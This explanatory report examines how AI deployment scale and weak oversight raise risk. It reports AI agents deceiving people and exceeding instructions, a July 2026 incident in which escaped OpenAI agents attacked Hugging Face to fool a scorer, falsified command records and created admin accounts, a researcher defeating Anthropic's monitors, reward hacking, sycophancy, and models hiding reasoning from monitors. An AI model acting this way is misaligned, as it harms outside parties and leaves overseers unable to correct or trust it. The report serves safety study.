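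A randomised trial could settle much of the dispute about ordinary harms. A company would give similar users the same agent and tools for similar work, and randomly choose which sessions required approval for each consequential action. Independent reviewers would then count the damage from each whole session, including damage that appeared weeks later, without knowing which sessions had required approval. The company could add a third group in which people did the work without AI, because an agent may do more harm with greater autonomy and still do less than a person would.

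If serious harm occurred in one in 10,000 sessions with approval and two in 10,000 without it, such a trial would need about 235,000 sessions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for a company that has already analysed 400,000 coding sessions. But a catastrophe that happened once in a billion sessions would almost certainly not occur in either group.

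## Does wider deployment only multiply harm, or also change its kind?

Wider deployment multiplies total harm even if the risk per use stays the same. It can also bring out failures that were too rare to appear in testing, and it lets a single fault affect a huge number of people at once. A shared fault can also make each case worse, because the people who would normally fix the problem cannot help everyone at the same time.

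### More users, more people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so that is about 1.2 million people a week, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* points out.

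This figure counts people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been in distress without it, and some may have found it helpful. To estimate the harm, we would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly and how often a bad response makes someone's distress worse. In an automated test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's newest model at the time behaved as intended 91 percent of the time. The other 9 percent can't be applied to the 1.2 million, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

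The count is also uncertain, because even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 800,000 of the 800 million users show these signs, and the detector finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.05 percent of everyone else. It would flag 720,000 people correctly and about 400,000 wrongly, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

Growth in use affects these numbers even if the system does not change. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.15 percent of that is 750,000 people. An increase from 750,000 to 1.2 million could therefore happen without any change in the model or in how troubled its users were.

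The effect of safety improvements also scales with deployment. OpenAI estimates that its safeguards and improved model cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses about self-harm and suicide by 65 percent. If use had grown by 60 percent over the same period, the total number of such responses would still have fallen by 44 percent.

### Failures too rare to appear in testing

Developers may test a model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions a day. Some queries are far more likely than others to produce a harmful answer, and most of the danger may come from a few that no tester tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate the danger of the worst query before anyone sends it.

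The method depends on the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. It might refuse a request 9,999 times and comply on the next attempt. Testers can therefore measure how close a query comes to causing a failure, even if a single attempt would look safe. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. They then make a forecast in five steps:

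1. Collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000, of the kind that the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate *p* for each query, either by generating many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
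5. Extend the line to much rarer queries, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel distribution. If they are right, −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that it halves:

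| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

Testers who tried each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But among 100,000 queries, the worst one would succeed about one time in ten, and a user who found it could repeat it until it worked.

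To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write many queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

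The average forecast error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the forecasts were off by no more than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of roughly 3,000. A single forecast is therefore a rough warning and a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

The researchers also forecast how a model would behave under 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those a company might write for a sales or medical assistant. They gave it multiple-choice questions in which one option involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance that the model would pick that option under any of these instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points. This is a good result, but the model may act differently as an agent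 than its answers to multiple-choice questions suggest.

All of these forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the sample. That assumption fails if attackers learn from each refusal, or if users start giving the model new kinds of work. The tests also covered increases of at most a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold. Finally, testers have to know which behaviour to look for.

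### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, a fault the company's testers had not been measuring. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains sycophancy as pursuing human approval above all else. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first post about the problem, preserved by Longterm Wiki, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

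OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users had given a thumbs-up. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update looked good in automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions.

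A bigger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped. It would have measured how much people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so OpenAI would have got the same misleading result with more confidence.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

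OpenAI did not report how many people the update harmed. If the later estimate of 0.15 percent also held in April, around 750,000 people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and those who used GPT-4o that weekend all risked getting the same bad advice. A thousand human counsellors might each give bad advice sometimes, but they would be very unlikely to all start flattering their clients on the same day.

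### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an organisation does not want to find a shared fault in its system. It used a fixed calculation and would not count as AI under most definitions, but an AI system applying the same rule would have done the same damage.

The government wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the system sent the person a request for an explanation. Anyone who failed to disprove the difference received a demand for repayment.

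Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the system would calculate A$1,000 of unreported income for each of those 13 fortnights.

The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so a debt calculated only from an average was unlawful. Such debts were also usually the wrong amount. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which covers a Royal Commission's findings, cites a government analysis from 2014, before the scheme began. The analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand.

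Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. According to the Royal Commission's report, quoted by barnoldlaw (2023), an officer would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask employers for more detailed records. Robodebt's designers intended to remove people from most of this process. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* gives the initial target as 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years. That is about 289,000 a year, or about 14 times the earlier number.

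Robodebt exposed everyone with irregular earnings who could not produce old payslips to the same error. If staff had made separate mistakes on their files, some people would have paid too much and others too little, and colleagues could have corrected individual cases. The scheme also left the department less able to put things right. Complaints strained its systems, and it had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

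The fault had been visible on a small scale in a 2015 pilot involving 2,600 people, when about 60 percent did not respond to the department. The Royal Commission concluded that if the full scheme had the same response rate, 60 percent of cases would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. Officials went ahead, and the concerns staff later raised had little effect.

In 2017 the department restored a manual step before it used averaging to calculate a debt, but it kept the averaging, which was unlawful, so a reviewer who applied the rule correctly still produced an unlawful debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that year that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during that investigation, and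 that another did so by misleading colleagues who were preparing the original proposal.

The government stopped averaging only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process were unlawful. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Money could not repair all of the damage. Some people who had received debt notices died by suicide, and the families of at least two said the scheme was a factor.

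### Different models, similar mistakes

AI models from different companies are less independent than they look, so using a variety of them gives less protection than it might seem to against a single fault affecting everyone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which two models were both wrong.

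| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not mean that models make the same mistake on 60 percent of all questions. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would give the same wrong answer more often than if they picked wrong answers at random.

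Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer errors, but those errors will be more likely to coincide.

This weakens the protection from having one AI model check another, because the checker marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company.

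They also simulated employers who use AI to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random and independently, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When the employers used a variety of AI models, about 20 percent got none. If all the employers used the same model to fill the same kind of job, they would all interview the same quarter and reject the other 75 percent. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable.

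However, a shared model had some benefits when the simulation let each employer hire only one person. Applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, since an applicant whom one employer liked tended to receive several offers. People who could apply to only a few jobs were also at less of a disadvantage. With random choices, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when every employer used the same model. The best-qualified applicants did worst under a shared model chosen at random. Employers did best when each used a recent model, even though those models made similar errors, because the models' accuracy mattered more than their variety.

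### Faster discovery and one fix for every copy

People who expect wide deployment to make AI safer argue that more users find faults sooner, and that one repair protects all of them. The GPT-4o update supports this. A few expert testers only vaguely sensed that something was wrong, but the problem was clear within two days of full release. OpenAI then changed the model's behaviour for all its users in one night, which no employer could do with a workforce. It also explained the failure publicly, so other developers could learn from it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) compares this explanation to a good report on a technical outage.

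Large companies can also study problems that a small one would see too rarely to measure. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A service that handled 10,000 messages would see about five, too few to tell whether a new model responded better than the old one. OpenAI had far more data and recruited more than 170 clinicians to help improve its models.

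How much this limits harm depends on how quickly the company repairs the fault. Suppose a fault causes harm in one use in a million, and the company notices it after 50 cases.

| Uses per day | Time until the company notices | Total cases if repair takes one day | Total cases if repair takes four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 14 years | 50 | 65 |
| 10 million | 5 days | 60 | About 14,700 |

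If the fault is repaired quickly, a thousand times as much use adds only ten cases, so the harm per use is far lower. A slow repair removes most of the advantage of finding the fault early. OpenAI began restoring the old model about three days after full release, while Robodebt continued for about four years, although staff and claimants had found the fault early on. Incentives explain this difference far better than technology does. OpenAI had a reputation to protect and users who could leave, while the department running Robodebt had promised savings that depended on the unlawful calculation.

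The ability to change every copy at once also creates risk. The faulty GPT-4o update reached users the same way its fix did. A company can reduce this risk by releasing updates to a small share of users first. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1 percent of users for two days, it would have exposed about 5 million weekly users instead of 500 million. But to detect the fault, it would also have needed a better measure of sycophancy than whether people liked the answers.

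Learning from failures is also of little use if the first one is a catastrophe. For those cases, a developer needs methods that can give a warning before anything has gone wrong, such as the forecasts by Jones and colleagues.

### A thousand faults or one shared fault

Whether a shared fault is worse than many separate ones depends on what triggers it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any day, so on average one copy fails each day. When a copy fails, the company takes it out of service for one day to repair the fault.

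| Type of fault | Total failures | Repairs needed | Most failures in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different faults | 1,000, half of them within two years | 1,000 | Usually 4 or 5 in the first year |
| One shared fault, triggered separately in each copy | About 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| One shared fault, triggered in every copy at once | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

If 1,000 copies share a fault that an unusual request triggers in each copy separately, they are much safer than if each had a different fault. The first failure warns the company, and perhaps one more copy fails while engineers prepare a repair, but the other 998 never fail. If the copies have different faults, repairing one does nothing for the rest, so each eventually fails.

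The advantage disappears if a common event, such as a bad update or a particular date, triggers the fault in every copy at once. The average is still one failure a day at first, because each day there is a one-in-1,000 chance that all 1,000 copies fail. But they fail together, so the first warning comes too late to protect anyone.

Each failure can also do more damage when many happen at once. If the company's staff can help ten customers a day, they can deal with failures that happen at different times on the day they occur. After 1,000 simultaneous failures, the last customers wait 100 days, and the average wait is about 50. A customer who cannot pay rent until the company returns a wrongly taken payment suffers much more from a 50-day wait than a one-day one. Severity in the expected-harm formula has risen along with the number of cases, so scale has done more than multiply the harm.

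Many AI systems can have both kinds of trigger. A coding agent may have an error that appears only with one rare file format, and its developer can fix the error after a few reports. The same agent also receives updates that change every copy. Large groups of agents can also influence one another, as in the July 2026 incident, which makes their failures even less independent.

### Counting incidents and use together

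Incident counts mean little without usage figures. Suppose a company reports 100 serious incidents in one year and 300 in the next, while use grows from 1 billion to 5 billion sessions. Incidents have tripled, but the rate has fallen from 100 to 60 per billion sessions.

Knowing what caused the incidents would be even more useful. If a single bad update caused 250 of the 300, the other 50 would put the rate of separate failures at 10 per billion sessions. That is a tenth of the earlier rate, assuming none of the first year's incidents shared a cause. The company would have become much better at preventing ordinary faults, while a new kind of failure caused most of the incidents. A regulator who saw only the total, or only the overall rate, would miss both changes.

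Companies could therefore publish, for each product:

- the number of sessions or actions
- the number of incidents at each level of severity
- how many incidents had the same cause, and how many people the largest group affected
- how long it took to notice each fault and to repair it

If scale only multiplies harm, the rate of harm per session should stay roughly constant as use grows. If the mix of users and tasks stays similar, a falling rate would be evidence that wider use helps developers find and fix faults. If shared faults become more important, large groups of incidents with a single cause should make up a growing share of all incidents.

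Because reports also depend on who complains, independent auditors could check a random sample of sessions each year, using the same definition of harm. Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated government decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. An outside expert who saw Robodebt's averaging rule could have spotted the fault from one example, before the department sent any debt notices.

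## Does risk rise when people see less of what AI systems do?

Harm can last longer when people see less of what an AI system does. Suppose an update makes the refund agent pay 10 wrong refunds a day. The shop will have paid 10 wrong refunds if the manager notices after one day, and 300 if nobody notices for 30 days, although the agent makes errors at the same rate in both cases.

Hidden faults can also get worse. Developers train many models by rewarding success, so if a model cheats and nobody notices, the training rewards the cheating and makes it more likely. Estimates of risk also become less reliable, because a clean record is weaker evidence of safety if the monitor misses most serious events.

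But a complete record protects nobody unless people look at it, understand it and act in time.

### Actions, reasoning and response

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), people judge this from the system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence. For many agents, that evidence includes written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

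Suppose the refund agent pays $80 to a customer whom the shop owed nothing.

| What people have | How it helps | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| A record of actions | It shows that the agent paid $80 | The payment looks like any other |
| Written reasoning | It may show that the agent paid to get rid of a difficult case | The agent may leave out its real reason |
| Someone ready to respond | That person can cancel the payment and have the agent corrected | The person may hear about it too late |

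Risk also depends on when people see what a system does. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before use, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A log that someone first reads a month later can help an investigator, but it comes too late to stop a payment it records.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

Outsiders see especially little of the agents that AI companies use internally, some of which run on unreleased models. METR tried to assess these agents in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

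METR examined whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

To assess means, METR examined what the agents could do. They were already doing significant engineering work inside the companies. Where people could easily check progress, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were noticeably worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

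METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them, as in the 44 incidents it collected. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards, which varied in quality. According to *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that current models, which needed to write out long chains of reasoning, would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

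METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

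This is a judgement about what was possible, and METR did not estimate how likely it was. The reassuring part also holds only if someone starts an investigation and models keep writing down their reasoning.

### The terms of METR's review

METR acknowledges that any company could silently withdraw from the exercise, for any reason, before approving the use of its private information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a company with worse results dropped out.

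The companies could also remove or anonymise private information. METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced these choices.

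However, the companies had no right to approve the final report. METR describes this as an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but it did not always have the same freedom in later work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) worked only from Anthropic's own internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

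### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which shows what can happen before anyone starts an investigation. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and it launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two agents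 were responsible.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Such tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to produce the required answers without doing the work. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer.

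Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, so their failures were correlated, and the copies also recruited one another.

Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is about one every 12 seconds. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

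### The warnings and what people did about them

OpenAI published its own technical account in August. It describes several occasions on which people saw part of the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people saw or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
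| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared service, which failed | After a second alert, staff found a serious break-in and took the service offline |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a concerned customer |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | After a third alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

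OpenAI found the link nine days after the intrusion began on 11 July, and more than three weeks after the alert on 27 June. Hugging Face had already ended the attack on its systems by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July.

The staff who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not realize that it existed, or how significant it was, when they dealt with the second alert a week later. Their repairs in early July fixed weaknesses in the shared service, but the agents kept the same tasks and were still inclined to look for a way around them.

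OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have, to measure the models' full abilities. This had a good reason, because a test with every safeguard on could make a dangerous model look harmless. But a company can keep watching an agent's actions when it stops blocking them, and such a test needs closer watching than ordinary use.

### How OpenAI explains the incident

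OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages that drew other agents away from their own work. It accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

OpenAI then reviewed the written reasoning from millions of earlier runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the main model. In some cases, training had rewarded the model for getting into parts of its environment that it was not supposed to use. This was the kind of hidden fault that gets worse, and OpenAI found it only after the attack.

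OpenAI also tested whether its normal safeguards would have helped. In early experiments, the tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that customers' agents use. A second model that reviews risky actions, as one does in Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that the company examined.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them by replaying an incident it already understood. In a live test, an agent whose action was blocked might have tried something else. The June alert also showed that flagging a problem does not necessarily stop it.

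OpenAI has since promised stronger isolation, more monitoring of written reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring that lead to a human response.

### The UN panel's reading

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviewed the evidence in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief dated 21 September 2026. The panel considers the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one way people could lose control of AI, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended.

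The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It points out that people managed to stop these agents, but that this does not show they could stop more capable ones. It thinks no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. It describes options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but makes no recommendations.

A company that knew only about its own case could easily mistake it for a fluke, but other companies have had incidents too. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) list incidents in which Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department, and in which Google's Gemini hacked several companies. They argue that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it.

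Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, went further than the panel in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. She called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

The outside investigation was limited to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, which OpenAI and the investigators agreed on. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any unpublished information from the report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

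METR had recently set out what a full investigation would require, as The Decoder reported. The investigators got only part of it.

| What METR wants for a full investigation | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, with slightly over 90 percent of the relevant activity |
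| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| A search of the training data | Not covered |
| Weeks or months | Six days at OpenAI's offices |

Some critics objected that OpenAI could take credit for an independent investigation while controlling its terms. They wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents.

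The investigators praised OpenAI for sharing so much so early, and worried that harsher treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. Their work is strong evidence about what the agents did and why, but it did not cover how effective the safeguards were or how OpenAI handled the incident. The account of how OpenAI missed the warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

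### Which views the incident supports

Nobody approved the agents' individual steps, which fits the view that risk grows as control passes to AI. The agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. This is consistent with the argument that long unsupervised runs are dangerous, although access to shared services mattered too.

Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the main model, but the company launched tens of thousands of agents, so counting users would have understated the scale of the test.

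Supporters of human oversight could reply that OpenAI's oversight was badly organised. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, staff had the causal power to stop the test in June, but the leaders lacked epistemic access. Once OpenAI investigated seriously, it halted the tests within about a day and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. This is consistent with METR's finding that agents could not withstand an active investigation. But OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a related version of the model on 29 July.

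The decision on 27 June gives some support to scepticism about human oversight. Staff did investigate the alert, unlike at Cigna, where review was a rubber stamp, but they misjudged it. The case for automated checks also has some support, because the monitoring tools raised all three alerts and people did not make good use of the first. However, the tools did not alert anyone to the attack on Hugging Face.

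The case therefore supports the claim that risk rises when people see less of what AI systems do, if "seeing" includes understanding the records and telling others what they contain. A single incident cannot show how often this happens. This one also doesn't show that a catastrophe is close, because the agents were trying to pass a test and people were able to stop them.

### Written reasoning as a window that may be closing

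In their written reasoning, the agents openly discussed how to deceive the scorer, and they seemed to assume that it would not read that reasoning. They focused much more on faking the record of their actions than on hiding their reasoning. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified at least one command, although the investigators found only small, obvious tests of the technique.

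A monitor that could read only the actions would have had the less trustworthy evidence. METR's test at Anthropic suggested something similar, since the researcher's notes would have revealed information that the actions did not.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called models' written reasoning a "new and fragile" opportunity for AI safety. They warned that monitoring this reasoning misses some misbehaviour, and that developers' design decisions could make monitoring less effective. Monitoring is also less useful if a model can solve hard problems without writing anything down, or if it can control what it writes.

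In March 2026 the second danger seemed remote. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described the models' lack of control as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's researchers were less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied how different stages of development affect both abilities.

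Wang, Low and colleagues found that models solve more problems without written reasoning when the underlying model is better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Training by reward, and training on text written by other models, can make a model better at controlling what it writes. Although these two abilities are imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, Wang, Low and colleagues expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. This is uncomfortable for developers, because better text prediction is one of their main goals.

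AISI reached a similar conclusion from testing models before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the same researchers, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, found that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI did not measure how often models leave out reasoning in ordinary use, and it still considers monitoring useful.

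These findings weaken one of the conditions behind METR's reassurance in the spring, which was that each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. By September, safety researchers were arguing that Astra did more of its reasoning out of sight. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had helped write the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

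The decline may not be inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its eventual answer. In tests on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, monitoring improved for all three. A developer would still need to show that the method works on its largest models and continues to work as those models improve.

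### More records than anyone can read

The main objection to demanding more visibility is that people already can't read all the records they have. Most of the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). If each contained 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 years of full-time work to read them all.

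The investigators therefore handed much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, which made some malicious behaviour seem more innocent than it was.

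Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They also concluded that they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI, so imperfect reading was far better than none in this case.

A rough formula shows when extra data helps:

**share of harmful actions stopped = share recorded × share of those noticed × share of those acted on in time**

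Suppose a company records 50 percent of harmful actions, notices 40 percent of those it records, and acts in time on half of those it notices. It stops 10 percent of all harmful actions. If it recorded everything, it could stop 20 percent. But if the same staff then had twice as much to read and noticed only 20 percent of the recorded harmful actions, the company would still stop only 10 percent. It could also have reached 20 percent without recording more, by acting in time on everything it noticed.

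OpenAI's problem in June was mostly with the last two factors. Its records were good enough for investigators to reconstruct most of the attack, and someone had noticed the message board twice. The records were still important, because without them OpenAI might never have learned that its training was rewarding the behaviour. But a company should judge its monitoring by how much harm it stops and how quickly.

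### What would settle the question

A company could measure how much visibility helps by planting harmless cases of misconduct in ordinary agent runs and randomly varying what monitors see and who receives their alerts. Some monitors would see only the agents' actions, while others would also see the agents' written reasoning. Some alerts would go to the usual on-call staff, and others to a dedicated team with authority to stop any run.

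The company would then compare catch rates, false alarms and the time taken to stop each run. It would need about 360 planted cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 60 and 70 percent. If written reasoning led to more alerts but staff stopped no more runs, the problem would be how staff respond to alerts. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether people miss more as written reasoning becomes less informative.

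Planted cases may be easier to catch than a model that hides its intentions, so skilled people could also take the model's place and try to defeat the monitors, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic. This would show how much skill an agent needs to avoid detection, and developers could compare that with their models' abilities.

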